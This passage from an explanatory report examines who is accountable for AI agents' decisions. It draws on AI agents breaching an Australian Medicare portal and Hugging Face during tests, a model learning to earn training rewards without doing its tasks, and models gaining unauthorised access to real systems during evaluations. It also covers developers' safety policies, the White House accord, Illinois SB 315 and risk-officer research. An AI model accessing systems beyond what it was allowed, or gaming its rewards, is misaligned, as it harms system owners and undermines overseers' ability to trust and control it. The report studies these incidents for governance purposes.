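| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach while reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
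| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | By now, the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | 92 |

OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of the first 54 days. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Services Australia. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

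Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is reasonable, since a mistaken warning can cause needless alarm, but Services Australia could have started work with little more than the portal's name and a description of the flaw. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. While OpenAI gathered facts, other attackers could have used the same flaw.

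The choice of recipient also caused delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as saying that people had seen the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. The retailer could avoid this by keeping a list of named contacts at its payment provider and carriers, with phone numbers that work at night.

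The Australian government was also responsible for some of the delay, because its staff took nine days to pass the news to the Prime Minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed the breach.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached patient records. The government called the impact relatively minor. The incident is direct evidence about an AI agent, but it does not show that the delay caused further harm.

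OpenAI now says it will notify affected organisations even when it doesn't fully understand an incident. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, but it is one case, and the company reported it while under scrutiny.

Telling the people affected is separate from telling the public. Raftari reports that Google notified three organisations whose systems its Gemini model had accessed during a test, but did not announce the incidents at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. The retailer could likewise tell the people affected by its Sunday fraud without announcing it publicly, unless an announcement would help other shops protect themselves.

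### Answerability and accountability

Answerability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision. Accountability also requires that an inadequate explanation can have consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work on public accountability. They count correction, remediation and institutional change as possible consequences, as well as sanctions. If Joan Pryce has to explain the Sunday losses to the directors but nothing can change as a result, she is answerable but not accountable.

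OpenAI was answerable for the Medicare breach, since it sent a senior executive to Sydney to take questions in public. But Kwon explained what "people" had been thinking without identifying who had decided to wait. OpenAI also changed its procedures, which was a limited consequence.

Nobody imposed a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says federal police had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. It adds that the agent had not broken any current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

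In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Albanese described mandatory reporting by AI companies as one of the recommendations, but as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit.

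The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. As described, the offence targets companies, so a conviction would not establish who at the company should have acted. The government has not published the full review, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the proposals.

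### Reviews without blame, and sanctions

Penalising companies for reporting an incident late encourages them to report it, but penalising them for the incident itself encourages them to keep quiet. HeadTopics says the Australian plans are expected to give some protection to companies that report in time. American aviation has offered similar protection since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes.

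Research in hospitals supports the idea that people report more errors when they feel safe doing so. In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight units, Amy Edmondson found more recorded errors in units whose nurses thought better of their managers. She concluded that nurses in those units were probably more willing to report errors. The study was small, and findings from hospitals and aviation don't show how people who supervise AI agents would behave.

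Punishing mistakes could make them less common but leave the retailer unaware of more of them. Suppose staff make 100 mistakes a year in running its agents and report 80 of them when they expect no blame. Suppose also that once the retailer starts punishing mistakes, staff take more care and make only 80, but report just 24. Unreported mistakes would then rise from 20 to 56 a year.

But some carelessness deserves a penalty. An owner who faces no consequences for skipping reviews may well skip them all, and an honest customer whom the agent refused has little reason to care that people learned from the review.

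The Sunday losses have two possible causes. In the first, a worker at a carrier's depot marked delivered parcels as lost and shared the refunds with the recipients. The fraud team had tested the agent thoroughly, the board knew the agent relied on carriers' scans, and nobody had suggested that a carrier's staff might falsify them. In the second, a fraud analyst told Pryce in writing that the agent accepted any theft claim with a police report number. Pryce launched the agent a week later without replying or telling the board.

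A review with no personal consequences would treat these cases alike, and after the ignored warning, analysts would conclude that writing to an owner achieves little. Cutting owners' bonuses in proportion to losses would also treat the cases alike, because the retailer lost £4,600 in each. Under that rule, owners would learn from the depot fraud to refuse anything that might go wrong, including agents that would have served customers well.

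The retailer could instead protect people who report promptly and make honest mistakes, and reserve penalties for concealment, deliberate breaches and ignoring warnings without giving a reason. The people who look for causes should not also decide on discipline, or witnesses will treat questions as accusations. The retailer should be frank about the limits of its promise, since it can't stop a court from demanding the review's notes.

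### The decision record

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes a decision record that would help reviewers tell the two cases apart. Someone writes it before the organisation acts, and it covers:

- the source of the evidence
- anyone who objected in advance, and their reasons
- the name of the decision-maker
- whether anyone could still stop the decision or undo it
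- the eventual result, which someone adds later

The proposal is mainly for companies that develop the most advanced AI, but the authors want the same record in banks, hospitals and other organisations that use it. A serious bad outcome, or a credible sign that the process had failed, would trigger a review. Reviewers would then judge the decision rather than its outcome:

| Reviewers' question | Depot fraud | Ignored warning |
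|---|---|---|
| Did the decision-makers disclose the evidence? | Yes, including the test results | No, the board never saw the analyst's message |
| Did they state what was uncertain? | Yes, the papers noted the reliance on carriers' scans | No, the papers did not mention false theft claims |
| Did anyone answer warnings in writing? | There were none | No |
| Did managers leave the critic alone? | There was no critic | Yes, so far |

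Pryce could use her record to defend herself after the depot fraud, and the retailer could concentrate on adding a second check on delivery. After the ignored warning, the retailer might bar her for six months from owning agents that handle money. The penalty should be the same even if no fraudster had noticed the flaw, because she would have taken the same risk. The retailer would discover such cases only if it also reviewed some decisions that had turned out well.

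Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging people by outcomes can make them avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Hindsight also makes a risk look obvious once it has cost £4,600. The retailer could give reviewers five old board files, only one of them from a case that led to a loss, and ask them to assess all five before telling them which one it was.

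Outcomes are still some evidence of an owner's judgement. If eight of her ten approvals ended badly, good paperwork would not remove the doubt. A written answer to a warning, such as "Noted, risk accepted", can also be worthless, so reviewers would have to ask whether the reason for accepting the risk was good at the time.

The record would protect objectors by keeping their names out of the public summary. An independent supervisor would see the full record, and the public would learn who owned the decision, whether anyone had challenged it and what happened. This protection would be weak at the retailer, where colleagues could guess which of seven board members had raised a fraud risk. The paper also says that an objector's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going ahead, which is harder to arrange than anonymity but probably more useful.

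The authors do not intend the owner's name to make one person responsible for a whole institution's failure, which could create a moral crumple zone. They also accept that a record provides only answerability, and they write that naming an owner serves no real purpose if the record can never lead to a consequence.

The paper sets four tests for an organisation's answer to a question such as who can stop an agent. The answer must name a person, give the date when the arrangement began or will begin, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. If the organisation has never used or tested the stop, it may admit that instead.

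"The duty manager can stop refunds at any time" includes no name, date or test result. A better answer would include the name of the person on duty this Sunday, the date the charter took effect, and the result of a drill timed by internal audit, in which stopping refunds took 30 minutes against a target of 14. That answer would pass, even though missing the target by so much is embarrassing.

The record and the tests are still proposals, without trial results. The authors acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not show that the measures would work. Three of the authors develop tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

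### The Senior Managers regime

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the most complete existing system of named responsibility, though it covers financial firms rather than AI. Parliament legislated for it after regulators struggled to hold individual executives responsible for failures at their banks in the 2008 financial crisis. It took effect for banks in March 2016, insurers in 2018, and most other regulated financial firms in 2019.

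Regulators must approve a senior manager before she starts the job. The firm sends the regulators a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she answers for. Firms must also certify each year that certain other employees whose work could cause significant harm are fit to do it.

When the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can act against her personally if she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The regulator has to prove that she failed to take them, because the government dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove they had acted reasonably. A senior manager can therefore oversee a costly failure without being penalised personally, as Pryce would after the depot fraud.

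Fines on senior managers have been rare. By the end of 2020, regulators had publicly fined one under the regime, Barclays chief executive Jes Staley, who paid £642,430 in 2018 after trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new IT system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank's main supplier was ready.

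The TSB case is the closer precedent for AI agents, since the retailer also depends on an outside company. It suggests that an owner has to ask what evidence supports a supplier's assurances, and that collecting them isn't enough to meet her duty. The low number of fines is harder to interpret, because managers may have become more careful or regulators may have found such cases difficult to prove.

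In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators proposed lightening the regime to halve the burden on firms. The proposals included replacing the certification rules in legislation with more flexible ones and requiring regulators' approval for fewer roles. Named senior managers would still answer for defined parts of a business.

When the PRA evaluated the regime in December 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said that the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is useful evidence that firms took the regime seriously, and writing down responsibilities probably had some effect. But the firms were answering the regulator that enforced the rules, and few would want to tell it that their managers behaved no better than before.

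Even honest answers could not show how much misconduct the regime prevented, because banks faced many other new rules and penalties in the same years. Researchers could better test its effect by comparing changes in misconduct from 2016 at banks, which joined that year, with changes at insurers, which joined at the end of 2018. They would still have to account for differences between the two industries, and for firms detecting more misconduct once someone had to answer for it.

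## Independence from the people who want the agent deployed

The retailer's charter lets Martin Hale refuse the refund agent, but he is an employee, and other people set his bonus, approve his budget and decide what information reaches him. If those people want the agent running before Christmas, he may never use that power. Conflict-of-interest rules for board votes don't solve this, because the pressure on him continues between meetings.

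### How a reviewer loses independence

Suppose Hale reports to the chief operating officer, who also manages customer service and has promised the directors shorter queues. Because she writes his appraisal and he knows which answer she wants, she can influence his decision without ordering him to approve anything. The usual remedy is to have him report to the directors' risk committee. But the committee may meet only four times a year, so he would get little day-to-day guidance. He would also stop attending the operations meetings where customer service first mentions its plans, so he might not hear about an agent until changing its design has become expensive.

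Pay can influence Hale even if nobody mentions it. Say he can earn a £10,000 bonus, half of which depends on savings from AI agents, and the refund agent accounts for a fifth of those savings. Refusing to approve the agent would cost him £1,000. The retailer could instead base his bonus on the quality of his reviews, measured for example by how many planted faults he finds. Someone would then have to judge the reviews, and Hale would have less reason to answer quickly.

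If the digital team pays for fraud tests from the refund project's budget, it can end the tests by saying that the money has run out. A separate budget prevents this but is slow to adjust when the workload changes. Hale has 240 days of testing a year, which gives him two days for each of the board's 120 requests, but he would have only one day for each if the number of requests doubled and the budget stayed the same.

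Dependence on the product team for information is probably the hardest problem to fix. The digital team built the agent, wrote its tests and summarised the results. Hale needs his own access to the logs, a copy of the agent to test, and an engineer who works for him. But after two years away from the digital team, that engineer may no longer know the payment system well. The retailer could borrow a different engineer from the digital team each year, but each would soon return to the colleagues whose work she had criticised.

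Finally, Hale may fear for his career, especially if his next promotion would be in operations. The retailer could require the risk committee's consent before anyone dismisses him, demotes him or cuts his pay. That would also make it harder to replace a reviewer who is slow or often wrong.

Independent review also takes time. If Hale's engineer needed five days to learn what the digital team already knew about each of the 120 requests, the work would take 600 days a year, or nearly three full-time engineers. The engineer could save time by independently repeating the digital team's tests when an agent first asks to pay money or delete records, and relying on the team's own results for routine renewals.

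The people who set an agent's permissions need some checking too. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that AI agents shift power within an organisation towards whoever controls their goals and permissions. At the retailer, that could be an engineer in the access team whom the directors have never met. Shariff proposes a score for the gap between official authority in an organisation and how people exercise it in practice. The score would be valid only after business, technical and governance staff had each confirmed it. Shariff has not yet tested the proposal.

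### The three lines around the refund agent

Under the three lines model, each group at the retailer would have its own work on the refund agent and its own reporting line:

| Line | Who at the retailer | Work on the refund agent | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Customer service and the digital team | Run the agent and check its payments every day | Chief operating officer |
| Second | Hale, with security and compliance staff | Set limits, challenge the tests, sample the daily checks | Chief executive and the directors' risk committee |
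| Third | Internal audit | Test whether the checks and Hale's reviews find faults | Directors' audit committee |

Suppose customer service staff record every morning that they have checked the refunds, but they open only those above £30. Hale samples their work but takes three months to notice that nobody has checked the smaller payments. Internal audit then asks him why it took so long and reports the answer to the directors. Hale might have settled the matter quietly if he worked for customer service, and nobody would have asked about the delay if internal audit worked for him.

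*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) argues for using the three lines of defense model in companies that develop and deploy advanced AI. The argument is theoretical, and the paper predates the widespread use of AI agents.

The model could reveal risks that nobody manages. For example, the digital team might assume that customer service looks for repeat claims from one address, while customer service assumes that the software does it. Schuett answers the objection that such gaps may be rare or minor by pointing to a public database that lists many AI incidents, some severe. He acknowledges that no public data show how many of them came from gaps in responsibility.

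Internal auditors could also find controls that seem adequate as written but fail in practice, such as the daily checks. Schuett thinks this is one of the best arguments for the model, though it depends on auditors being able and willing to look for such failures.

His last argument is that directors get most of their information from executives, and internal audit gives them a source that doesn't answer to those executives. An outside auditor could do some of this, but would know less about the company, might not get to see sensitive work, and would usually review the company only at a single point in time.

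Schuett also reviews the model's record in other industries, where critics have found weaknesses. Staff who take risks often earn more from profits than from caution. Risk specialists can work so closely with these staff that they adopt the same attitudes, or may lack the skill to challenge them. The specialists may also not realise that the business chooses what they see. Some internal auditors intervene too late or side with management. Each layer adds cost, and may create false security if everyone trusts people in another layer to find the problem.

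Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, though it is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. Evidence on internal audit alone is slightly better. In one survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But passing an audit may make managers feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen.

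### Strong risk officers in banks

Banks provide better data because they publish their losses, their executives' pay and their committees' membership. The best-known study, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), covers more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies. It is about financial risk, not AI.

Ellul and Yerramilli scored each company every year on a risk management index, which measured the standing of its risk staff as well as whether it had any. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The index also reflected how often the directors' risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

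Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market during it, fewer bad loans, and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

The risk officers may not have caused the difference. A cautious chief executive might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have been safer even without the officer. A bank's risk-taking could also affect its score on the index. A bank that expects to take more risk may strengthen its risk department first, which would make strong departments look less useful than they are. But a bank making large profits from risky loans may sideline the officer who objects to them, which would have the opposite effect.

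Ellul and Yerramilli reduced these problems by using the previous year's score and by comparing each company with itself over time. That comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a long tradition of caution, but not the effect of a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and sells the risky loans in the same year.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, found that appointing a chief risk officer could make things worse. Among more than 150 large US banks, those that appointed one went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives that worried regulators. The paper suggests that many of these officers saw their job as raising returns for a given level of risk, and that trading managers policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk.

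The two studies measured different outcomes, so both could be right. A bank might hold more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days. Ellul and Yerramilli's index also counted pay and rank, which a newly appointed officer may not have. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, suggests that the reporting line matters. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the directors had better returns in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. That study has the same difficulty with causation, and shareholders' returns are a poor measure of harm to customers.

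For the retailer, the bank studies moderately support giving Hale rank and access to the directors along with his title. They also suggest a risk that the digital team's engineers will leave the search for faults in their own agents to him. If the team found 30 faults a year before his appointment and finds ten afterwards, this may be the reason, or the agents may have improved.

### Interviews with responsible AI staff

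Researchers have also interviewed people whose job was to make AI products fairer or safer, and these interviews reveal pressures on reviewers that bank data can't show. Most of the interviews took place before AI agents were common, so they concern AI in general.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. They often could not tell who was responsible for a problem, and most said their company's incentives did not match its stated mission. Several had trouble getting credit for the work in performance reviews. Some had left their organisations by October 2020, about a year after the interviews, though the paper does not give their reasons.

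Rakova and colleagues then held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to outside investors, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. Hale has less power than that, because the directors can reverse his refusals on appeal. A veto that nobody can reverse would protect reviewers from pressure, but it would also make their mistakes permanent.

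More companies had dedicated responsible AI teams by the time *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) was published. The study draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and other events in 2022. Colleagues were usually friendly to these staff, but product managers controlled the time and money. The staff generally could not require changes before a launch, so they had to persuade people.

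The need for goodwill affected how these staff worked. One interviewee worried about contacting engineers too often, because she needed to stay on good terms with them. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This can be effective, but it gives a reviewer little to say when the safest choice is not to release the product at all. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

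People also feared for their careers. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to report problems close to a launch and saw nothing that would protect him if he did. Interviewees said colleagues from marginalised backgrounds often faced more of this pressure.

Working closely with product teams also had advantages. Interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them during early design, while changes were still easy to make. A reviewer who joined only at the final test would be more independent, but could do little except approve the product or delay it.

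The people who agreed to talk may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews could exaggerate the problems if dissatisfied staff were keener to take part, or understate them if the most frightened staff refused. Neither study tested whether more independent staff led to safer products.

More recent research shows some improvement. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Later studies described more specialised jobs, formal policies and oversight boards, and some companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This figure counts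 papers, so it doesn't show what share of companies do this.

In finance, healthcare and personnel management, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. A retailer that gave Hale a veto but no engineer would be doing much the same. Deng and colleagues counted 106 interview studies and only two controlled experiments, so researchers know far more about what staff experience than about which arrangements work. Several members of the review team work at Microsoft, which develops AI, although their findings are unflattering to the industry.

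### Checks from outside the company

Everyone who works for a company depends on it for their pay, so two American measures from 2026 add outside auditors. Both apply to companies that develop advanced AI models, not to ordinary businesses that use agents.

#### The White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text, each company agreed to:

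- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of directors to receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company fixes what they find

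This resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added. But the wording does not specify whom the internal team should report to, so a company could place it under the executive in charge of launches and still claim to have kept its promise. The team also has to ensure that the company fixes problems, and it would be a poor judge of repairs it had managed itself.

The accord cannot force a company to do anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so a company can choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. The four commitments have no deadlines and don't require anyone to publish the results. But they give employees and journalists a specific promise to ask about. The accord also says that turning the steps into law may later make sense.

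The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards. Since companies don't have to report their progress, outsiders can't easily tell which of them have appointed an auditor or a committee. Two months later, on 26 November, the law firm A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) noted that details of the US government's voluntary programme for outside testing of leading developers were still unpublished.

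#### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law includes penalties, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The audits apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

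From January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) lists what the framework must cover, including internal governance and the risk that a model used inside the company could get around oversight. That risk matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

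The law also addresses reviewers' fear of harming their careers. Large developers will have to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports and will be barred from retaliating against employees who use it. This would have helped the man who left his AI ethics job. However, an employee who reports an unusual fault may be easy to identify even without a name.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
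|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody; six companies volunteered | Large frontier developers |
| Outside audit | Promised, with no date | Every year from 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | Whether controls work as intended | Whether the developer follows its safety framework |
| Publication | No commitment | Redacted summary; state officials also receive reports |
| Penalty | None | Up to $3 million per violation |

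The penalty figure comes from CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, which describes the bill as the legislature passed it in May. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and private citizens cannot sue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, one maximum penalty would be 0.6% of a year's revenue. For the largest developers it would be a much smaller share, so a damaging audit summary might worry them more.

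During the debate, Jeremy Kudon, whose coalition represents startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). The revenue threshold largely answers this objection, since a startup with sales of $20 million would not need an audit. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, raised a more serious concern, that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, but two such firms could still reach different conclusions about the same developer.

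Another weakness of the design is that an auditor who checks a developer against the developer's own framework may have to pass a company that set itself easy targets. The law limits this by listing subjects the framework must cover and prohibiting material false statements about catastrophic risk. The developer also hires the auditor, so the auditor may worry about losing a client much as Hale worries about his bonus. Changing auditors every few years would make the auditor less dependent on the developer, but each new firm would have to learn the developer's systems.

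It is too early to judge the results. The ban on false statements and a duty to file annual disclosures begin on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers moved the bill's main effective date from 2027 to 2028 before passing it.

From 2028, the retailer may be able to read an audit summary for the company that supplies its model, if that company is large enough. The summary would cover dangers such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon. It would not cover whether the retailer's refund agent accepts false claims about lost parcels, so the retailer would have to commission that test itself. The directors' audit committee should choose the tester, rather than the digital team, because the test would assess the digital team's work.

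## Safety officers and committees at AI developers

The company that supplies the retailer's model has to make similar decisions. Someone there decides when to release the model and what the company's own staff may do with it before then. The attack on Hugging Face showed that internal use matters too. The evidence in this section covers advanced AI models and the agents that run on them, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

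### Who approves a model

Developers describe their procedures in published safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns below describe arrangements from 2025, which either company may have changed since:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person he designates, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils approve plans for models that reach a warning threshold |
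| Holder or chair | The policy doesn't name the officer | Zico Kolter chaired the board's Safety and Security Committee | Shane Legg led the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council |
| Who else has a say | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one special case | Board may reverse a decision | More than one council may review the same plan |
| Internal use | Covered if the model does large-scale, fully autonomous research or could otherwise pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Covered for agents that substantially advance what AI can do | Covered for large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |

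Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Staff draft each report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for its models can go ahead. They tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

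The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks, plays a major part in the decision. Anthropic is right to require these extra approvals, since a company could use the argument to justify almost any release. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major part. If the chief executive and the officer do, they can decide whether they need anyone else's approval.

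The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions on development and deployment, so a refusal would presumably block a release. However, the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and no rule against replacing an officer who refuses. It is therefore unclear whether the officer would pass Wang and Liu's test for an independent authority.

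In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone that senior can understand the tests and get the chief executive's attention, but he also has to judge work he helps lead. The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches. To reduce this conflict, Anthropic lets staff report instead to an executive who doesn't work under the officer, and includes a director among the recipients of any complaint about the officer.

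The Trust can elect some of the directors and, over time, a majority of them. It could eventually replace a board that neglected safety, but not quickly enough to stop a release planned for next week. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the Trust gained two powers in April 2026 that it can use more quickly. It can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request a review of the August report. The trustees may have been satisfied with that report.

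Without such a request, the policy requires an outside review only if the report both covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that outside readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions.

The policy also covers models that Anthropic never releases if they do large-scale, fully autonomous research for the company, or if the company judges that they could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. The August report discussed an internal model called Model 2, which thezvi describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. But approving a model for internal use does not mean approving each agent that runs on it. One employee's agent might only read documents while another's can delete files, and the policy doesn't require a register that would show the difference.

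OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advised under the 2025 framework, and the chief executive could reject its recommendations. The framework also stated that the board could reverse his decisions. Directors can normally overrule a chief executive, but putting this in writing makes it easier for a worried employee to know they can go to the board. Anthropic's policy instead gives one safety official a part in the decision.

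Some developers may not separate these roles. According to thezvi, Elon Musk said in the months before the August report that his company xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. That could leave nobody with the job of refusing a launch.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

Anthropic's 2024 policy kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026.

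Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not reliably show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly on safety and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

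According to the policy, if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and then none would pause.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes another justification for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. The retailer's owners have a similar reason to avoid a high risk tier when it brings a slower answer.

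The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that readers could easily have thought it was binding.

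Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind.

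Anthropic says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and version 3.1 made clear that it remains free to do so. But a safety officer who wants a delay is in a stronger position if the company has already promised one, because the officer doesn't have to win the argument again for each model.

Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still came to view the new policy fairly positively, partly because they had doubted the company would ever have paused and partly because the risk reports disclose more. They suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval for models above a certain capability. This seems a good compromise, because the directors would decide before deployment instead of hearing about it afterwards.

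Anthropic has continued to adjust its thresholds. Under the July version of its policy, dramatic help from AI does not by itself cross the threshold for automated research if the overall pace of AI progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic argues that the trend might then continue without accelerating. thezvi warns that companies rushing towards a release will generally find reasons why a threshold shouldn't count, so they should need very good evidence before relaxing one. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, which is a stronger check than the policy places on most individual decisions.

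### Pauses before and after the incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes several times that year when the company stopped or reversed work for safety reasons:

| Decision | Trigger | Did Anthropic already know of the break-ins? |
|---|---|---|
| Discard three days of training on the Mythos Preview model in February | The model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly | No |
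| Freeze changes to training environments for about a month in April | Faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could check them | No |
| Move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April | The security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences | No |
| Halt outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly the company's own | Models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Yes |
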